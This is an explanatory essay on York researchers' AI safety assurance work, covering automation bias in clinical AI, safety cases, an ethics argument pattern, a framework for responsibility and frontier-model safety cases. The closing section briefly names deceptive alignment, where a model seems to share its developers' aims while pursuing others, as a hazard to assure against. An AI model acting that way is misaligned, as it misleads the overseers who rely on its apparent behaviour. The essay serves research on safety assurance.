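One reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. People may fail to act because the system didn't alert them, or may follow its bad advice. Sujan and colleagues cite a study of clinicians reading heart traces. Correct computer advice made them more accurate, but wrong advice reduced their accuracy from 56% to 48%. In another study, electronic prescribing support reduced errors when it worked, but increased them by about a third when it missed a problem or gave wrong advice. Reliance can also develop quickly. Researchers gave 49 experienced drivers a partly self-driving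 car for a week and told them its limits. By the end, most were spending about 80% of the journey on their phones or reading.

Handover from AI to hospital staff is another problem. Suppose an automatic insulin pump becomes less able to control a patient's blood sugar. It has to detect this and alert a nurse at the right time, because an early alarm may be false and a late one leaves little time to act. The designers also have to decide whether the pump should report only the problem or also the adjustments it has already made. Hospital staff have structured ways to hand patients over to each other, and Sujan and colleagues ask whether people and AI need an equivalent.

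The pump also needs information from the staff. If a nurse gives another drug and nobody records it where the pump can read it, the pump will calculate its doses as though the patient had not received it. In the long term, clinicians may lose skills as they practise less. The quality of the data could then fall too, because developers often train and test models against human judgements.

Sujan pursued these questions in the AAIP's project on infusion pumps in a Derby intensive care unit. University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* lists his analysis of how staff manage infusions in practice, which mapped how everyday tasks depend on one another. Sujan, White and colleagues (2022) then interviewed people about an AI-based pump for *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare*. The systematic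 review *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists 26 interviewees, including four nurses and two pharmacists. Patient Safety Learning (2022) describes them as patients, hospital staff, developers and regulators. The interviewees discussed what people and the pump would need from each other, gaps in regulation, and how hospitals should handle incidents that involve AI.

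When a nurse checks a pump, Sujan writes, the visit is also a chance to find out how the patient is feeling, and both patients and staff value this. A pump that needs fewer checks could therefore save time and still make care worse, and no test of its dosing would show this. The relationship between staff and patients became one of the principles in Sujan, Pool and Salmon (2022), *Eight human factors and ergonomics principles for healthcare artificial intelligence*, along with workload, automation bias and situation awareness (people's grasp of what is going on around them).

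### The clinician as a safeguard

The two approaches overlap. Sujan wrote the 2020 paper *Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* with Hawkins and Habli, and he and Jia both worked on the BIG Argument. Jia's list of causes for a sudden change of dose includes a doctor accepting bad advice because of automation bias. In her sepsis workflow, doctors give their own choice first so that researchers can measure how much the model changes it.

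They differ more over evidence. Jia's safety cases divide the problem into hazards and support each claim with test results or a list of controls. In the prostate case, the instruction that pathologists should make the final decision is a control for seven of the eight hazards. In Sujan's view, that instruction is not enough, because the software may change how well pathologists do their own work. The study of heart traces gives direct reason for concern, since the clinicians in it also made the final decision.

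The way the NHS trusts used Paige makes this more pressing. The US regulator approved the cancer detection module only as a check after pathologists had made their own judgement. The British approval also allows pathologists to consult it while reading the slide, as they did at the trusts. They have to click a button to see the result, which encourages them to think first, but unlike the sepsis workflow, this one doesn't require them to record an opinion before they click.

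Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't fully evaluate how well pathologists and the software work together. They propose that hospitals log the decisions of both, record the reasons for disagreements and audit them regularly. This would produce the kind of evidence Sujan asks for. His own interviews and reviews identify what could go wrong, but they can't show how often pathologists will follow a wrong result from this software. Jia and colleagues expect this to be difficult to measure, partly because there is no good baseline for the risks of pathologists' decisions without AI.

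## How did Zoe Porter bring ethics and responsibility into the safety argument?

Zoe Porter has worked on two questions that a conventional safety case leaves open: whether a system is fair to the people who bear its risks, and who should answer for any harm it causes. Both come up in *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019), an early paper she wrote with Habli, McDermid, an engineer from Bosch, a hospital doctor and a lawyer. The paper argues that when people hand decisions to machines, gaps open in engineering, moral responsibility and the law.

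### Three gaps

The engineering gap, which Burton and colleagues call the semantic gap, is the difference between what designers want a system to do and what they can write down. A car should normally stay on its own side of a solid centre line, but if an obstacle blocks the lane, other drivers may expect it to cross. Human drivers use their judgement, whereas a manufacturer has to decide in advance, for streets that will change after the car is sold. Burton and colleagues argue that letting the car learn from examples only moves the problem, because engineers then have to show that what it learned matches what they meant. In their illustration, a network rates an object 83% likely to be a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a person, it gives 26% for a pedestrian and 67% for a road sign.

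The responsibility gap concerns blame. A view that goes back to Aristotle holds that people deserve blame for an outcome only if they had control over it and understood what they were doing. The car's designers helped cause its behaviour, but they may have been unable to control or foresee it. Burton and colleagues concluded that for some accidents, moral responsibility may not belong to the manufacturer, the operator or the user, even in principle.

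The liability gap concerns compensation. In English law, an employer usually has to compensate anyone whom an employee negligently injures in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Suppose a firm replaces a delivery driver with a self-driving van, and the van injures a pedestrian. The van is not a legal person and can't commit a civil wrong, so the firm has no employee's wrong to answer for. The pedestrian could instead sue the manufacturer under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, and would have to prove that the van was defective, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer also has a defence if the defect arose after it supplied the van, which is hard to disprove when the software keeps learning. The pedestrian could therefore bear the loss. Burton and colleagues argue for "tech neutrality" in this branch of law, partly so that the law doesn't distort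 firms' decisions about adopting such systems.

They address the moral gap with reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls. People compare their judgements about particular cases with their principles and the facts, and revise any of these until they fit together acceptably. In the version for cars, a mixed team with nothing to gain from the result would discuss simulated situations at the edge of what the car can handle, such as whether it may break the speed limit to avoid an obstacle. The designers would then choose the car's behaviour more knowingly, which would give them more of the control and understanding that blame requires. The method is only a partial solution because it doesn't deal with events after the design phase.

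The paper lists its six authors alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who did what. Porter is probably the main source of the part on reflective equilibrium, since she was the only one of the six in a philosophy department and the idea returns in the later work on which she is first author.

### The ethics assurance argument

Porter then applied the form of a safety case to a broader claim. In *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) set out an argument pattern called PRAISE. Its top claim is that using a particular system for a particular purpose in a particular place will be ethically acceptable, meaning that "affected stakeholders could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it". Under this test, which they take from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an objection counts only if it would be reasonable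 from someone who also wants an outcome that others can accept.

Four principles from medical ethics support the claim: the system should do good, avoid causing unjustified harm, respect people's autonomy, and treat them justly. A fifth principle, transparency, provides the information people need to check the other four.

The engineers first make three tables showing how the system affects each group of people. One lists benefits, one lists the risks that remain after safety work, and one lists constraints on people's freedom to run their own lives. In the argument about justice, the engineers then use all three tables to judge whether the overall distribution is fair. Justice comes directly below the top claim, so a large total benefit isn't enough if the wrong people bear the risks and constraints.

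Porter and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an imaginary robot taxi service that runs from a city's main railway station. Some of their entries, in simplified form, are:

| Group | Possible benefits | Possible risks and constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Easier and cheaper travel | Injury, loss of privacy, having to share the taxi with a drunken party at night |
| Pedestrians and residents | Safer streets, cleaner air | Injury, unwanted filming, pressure to change their daily habits |
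| Human taxi drivers | None, unless someone compensates them | Loss of work |
| The operator | Income | Legal and financial trouble, damage to its reputation |

The reasoning about justice has three steps. The team first looks for combinations of risk and benefit that it should not allow. No group may bear only risks, and anyone who bears a risk for a minimal benefit must be compensated. The taxi drivers' situation fails this test, so the plan has to change, for instance by offering them retraining or other work. The paper's working assumption is that nobody should deploy the system if the team can't remove such a combination.

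The team next asks whether the service would entrench existing inequalities. Passengers in general might gain while disabled people can't use the taxis, or poorer residents might have to go further to find affordable transport. Finally, the team and representatives of the people affected use reflective equilibrium to discuss what remains. They might agree to the service on condition that the council publishes air quality figures and reconsiders the scheme if pollution exceeds an agreed limit.

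### Can an argument settle a dispute about values?

Porter and colleagues describe the diagram as a framework for human deliberation, and warn against automating it or treating it as a checklist. The discussion should end in an arrangement that everyone can endorse without "unpalatable compromises", though the rules about unfair combinations can block a system before that discussion starts.

How far this works depends on the kind of dispute. If residents and the operator disagree about whether the taxis will make the air cleaner, measurements can settle it. If everyone accepts that no group should bear only risks, the tables can reveal a plan that breaks that rule. But if the drivers reject retraining as inadequate and the council thinks the offer is generous, each side can call the other unreasonable, and the pattern includes no further test of reasonableness. People can use it to find exactly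 where they disagree, but they still have to make the decision themselves.

Porter and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They warn that powerful participants could turn the discussion into "a forum to prioritise dominant interests", and they doubt that real participants could reason as Rawls proposed, as if they didn't know their own place in society. They recommend strong representation for the most vulnerable groups and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion focused on its purpose. This may make the process fairer, but it also gives considerable influence to whoever chooses the representatives and the independent person.

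Another difficulty is that the authors have no settled way to measure psychological harm, loss of privacy or constraints on autonomy, and they leave open what makes a constraint "undue". They also ask how far the list of affected people should extend, since it could include the people who mine minerals for the chips, or future generations. A short list makes the argument manageable but can make a harmful system look acceptable.

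Luke Munn calls AI ethics principles meaningless, isolated from engineering practice and toothless. The pattern best answers the charge of isolation, because it puts the principles into a format that safety engineers already use. It cannot enforce them by itself, and its authors rely on regulators to do that.

They propose sensible tests of success: whether people can complete the argument for a real system, whether it raises issues that other methods miss, and whether it leads to changes that make the outcome fairer. The robot taxi example can't meet any of these tests because the taxi is imaginary. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) still described the ethics argument as "ongoing work" in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*.

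### Who is responsible for what?

The ethics argument deliberately leaves out responsibility, which its authors thought needed a separate argument. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) address responsibility in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, which shows how many different things the formula "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" can mean.

The actor can be an AI system, a person or an institution. The occurrence can be a decision, action or omission, by a machine or by people, or a consequence such as an injury. The authors mark a machine's decisions, actions and omissions with a star to distinguish them from human ones. They then separate four senses of "responsible", adapted from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

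| Sense | Meaning | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | The actor was a cause of what happened | The actor was a necessary part of a set of factors that together were enough to bring it about |
| Role | The actor had a task or duty | The role should be clear, suited to the context, achievable, and free of conflict with other duties |
| Legal liability | The law can punish the actor or order compensation | In negligence: a duty of care, a breach of it, and resulting harm of the kind the duty covers |
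| Moral | The actor has to justify what happened, and may deserve blame | Causation, control and foresight, and for blame also a failure to meet a moral duty or standard |

An AI system can have tasks and cause harm, but it can't be legally liable, because no legal system treats it as a person. Porter and colleagues hold that it can't be morally responsible either, because it can't choose to act otherwise.

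Separating the senses prevents the common mistake of treating being a cause as sufficient for blame, when it is only necessary. NHS England has advised safety incident investigators to avoid the word "cause" because of its association with blame. The authors think investigators can study causes more freely if they remember that fault requires further conditions.

The paper also takes a firmer position than *Mind the Gaps*. In 2019, Porter and her co-authors accepted that nobody might be morally responsible for some accidents. In 2025, she and her colleagues wrote that responsibility must trace back to people and institutions, "unless we are to allow that responsibility can simply evaporate". That is a reason to look harder for responsible people, but it doesn't prove that someone always had enough control and foresight to deserve blame.

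### A collision at sea

In the fictional worked example, an operator on shore is controlling a cargo ship without a crew as it sails between two ports. The operator sees that it is on course to hit a crewed vessel, but the connection fails before they can act, and the ship switches to autonomous mode. It is raining heavily, and salt covers the camera lenses because nobody has maintained them properly. The ship's neural network can't identify the other vessel in time, so the ship doesn't change course. The other crew expect it to follow the international rules for avoiding collisions, and by the time they realise it won't, they can't get out of the way. Several of them die.

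The diagram shows this as a chain of events in boxes, linked by arrows, and adds the senses of responsibility in layers. The causal layer connects the actors to the events, including the owner to the dirty cameras and the manufacturer to the decision that the collision-avoidance system was safe to install. The next layer marks who had a duty to prevent each event. In the liability layer, a solid line stands for a claim that succeeds and a dashed line for one that somebody could pursue. The last layer shows moral responsibility in the same way.

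The drawing helps most with the operator, who is the obvious person to blame. The operator had a duty to steer the ship away and didn't do it. But the connection was down, so the operator had no control over that failure and isn't morally responsible for it. An added box covers whether the operator could have done something else, such as raise an alarm. If an alarm was possible and the operator had a moral duty to raise it, the operator may still bear some of the blame.

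The example also shows that legal liability and blame can fall on different parties. Tracing the network's failure to a particular company could be extremely complicated, so a lawyer might prefer to sue over the cameras. In the example, a claim against the ship's manufacturer succeeds, but the owner, who could have foreseen that dirty cameras might lead to a collision, may be at least as much to blame.

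The diagrams don't show how much responsibility each party bears, or when engineers have done enough to make a system safe, given that no network will recognise every obstacle. The authors left out regulators to simplify the case, and they could stipulate facts that a real inquiry would have to work out. The method is therefore most useful for making sure that an inquiry considers everyone, including companies far from the accident.

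Porter is the first author of this paper, but the framework is not hers alone. According to the paper, Porter, Philippa Ryan, Phillip Morgan, Bernard Twomey and Paul Noordhof all helped with the ideas, the first draft and the revisions. Joanna Al-Qaddoumi worked on the ideas and the draft, and McDermid and Habli worked on the ideas and revisions. Morgan and Al-Qaddoumi are from York Law School, and Noordhof, whose work on causation the paper uses, is from the philosophy department. The notation builds on earlier work led by Ryan. Laura Fearnley, who also works on causation and responsibility, was among those who commented on the paper.

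### Clinicians who take the blame

The operator's position resembles that of a doctor who uses AI. Porter and colleagues discuss two names for the problem. A "liability sink" is a person who bears the legal liability for a system's failure, often because that person is the easiest to sue. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who takes the blame, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Their real example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent, but no one else carried criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures at Uber.

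In hospitals, the risk is greatest with software that recommends a treatment. Many other people design, test and buy the system, but the clinician makes the final decision and may carry all of the liability for following wrong advice. *Mind the Gaps* had already described the clinician's dilemma. Doctors get less use from the software if they work out their own answer every time, but if they accept its answers without question, the software is in effect making the decision.

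The criteria for a fair role can be used to examine this before anyone suffers harm. The prostate cancer safety case relies on the pathologist's final decision as a control for most hazards. Porter's framework adds the question of whether pathologists have the time and information to do this. If they don't, the control is weak, and blaming them if it fails may be unjust.

Tom Lawton, the doctor who co-wrote *Mind the Gaps*, has proposed a more drastic answer. According to Porter and colleagues, he and others argued in 2025 that health services should use only AI that presents information, not tools that make direct recommendations, until product liability law changes. This would protect clinicians, but it would also keep systems such as the AI Clinician off the wards, even if their advice could help patients. The line between information and recommendation is also not always clear. For example,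 software that marks a slide as suspicious gives no instruction, but a pathologist who ignores the mark and misses a cancer will have to explain why.

### The BIG Argument

In March 2025, Habli and colleagues brought the group's strands of work together in the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) Argument. The argument is balanced because it treats safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. It integrates the social, ethical and technical sides of assurance, and it is grounded in established safety practice.

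Lloyd's Register Foundation says the proposal builds on three frameworks: PRAISE, SACE and AMLAS. They fit together because Porter and her co-authors had allowed for SACE and AMLAS in PRAISE. Their argument about unjustified harm includes physical safety, and they had named AMLAS as guidance for checking the data behind a learned component. For the robot taxi, the top claim would be that the service is ethically acceptable. Engineers would use SACE to argue that the whole vehicle is safe on the city's streets, and AMLAS to argue that its pedestrian detector meets the resulting requirements.

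BIG takes from Porter the published ethics argument, PRAISE, which lets engineers ask who benefits and who bears the risk within the same structure they use to ask whether the system is safe. She didn't co-write BIG, but Habli and McDermid worked on both. Her part is easy to overlook. In the University of York's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy announces world-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI*, McDermid names SACE and AMLAS but not PRAISE.

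Habli and colleagues also extend the approach to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. These can be hazardous in new ways, and people use them in settings that nobody defined in advance. The Foundation, which is the group's main funder and so not a neutral judge, says that BIG fills "a critical gap" in the safe deployment of these models. The gap is real, however, since AMLAS mainly concerns narrower models.

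### Safety cases for frontier models

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) applies the same tradition to the safety cases that AI alignment researchers have proposed for frontier models. All three authors are at York, so the paper extends York's position and is not an outside assessment of it. Habli is the first author of BIG, and Morgan co-wrote both *Mind the Gaps* and the responsibility paper.

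Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that alignment researchers borrow the name of the safety case but too little of the method. Much of the alignment work consists of testing a finished model for dangerous abilities and, when none are found, using that result to argue that the model is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, including but not limited to testing, and not merely because it didn't crash in tests. They want developers of frontier models to start with hazards and to record how they reduced each one, from before training until the model's retirement. Their case study covers two hazards: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others.

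Some of their criticisms are about technique. For example, one published argument rests its claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack directly on evidence, without explaining why that evidence is enough. They also object to the suggestion that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable systems, because the more powerful and opaque a model is, the more careful its developer needs to be.

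The comparison with aircraft has a limit, which *Mind the Gaps* helps to explain. Aircraft engineers can specify what each part should do and design it to do that. Developers of a general-purpose model can't write a complete specification, and careful training decisions don't guarantee what the model will learn. The safety argument for a model therefore has to rely more on tests of the finished product than the argument for an aircraft does, even if developers adopt everything else that Feakins and colleagues recommend.

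Greenblatt, an alignment researcher, makes the more basic objection that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers would do better to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt's criticism applies to cases that merely confirm a decision. But that criticism is close to Leveson's worry, and a developer who wants to release a model can record every hazard from the start and still judge the evidence too favourably.
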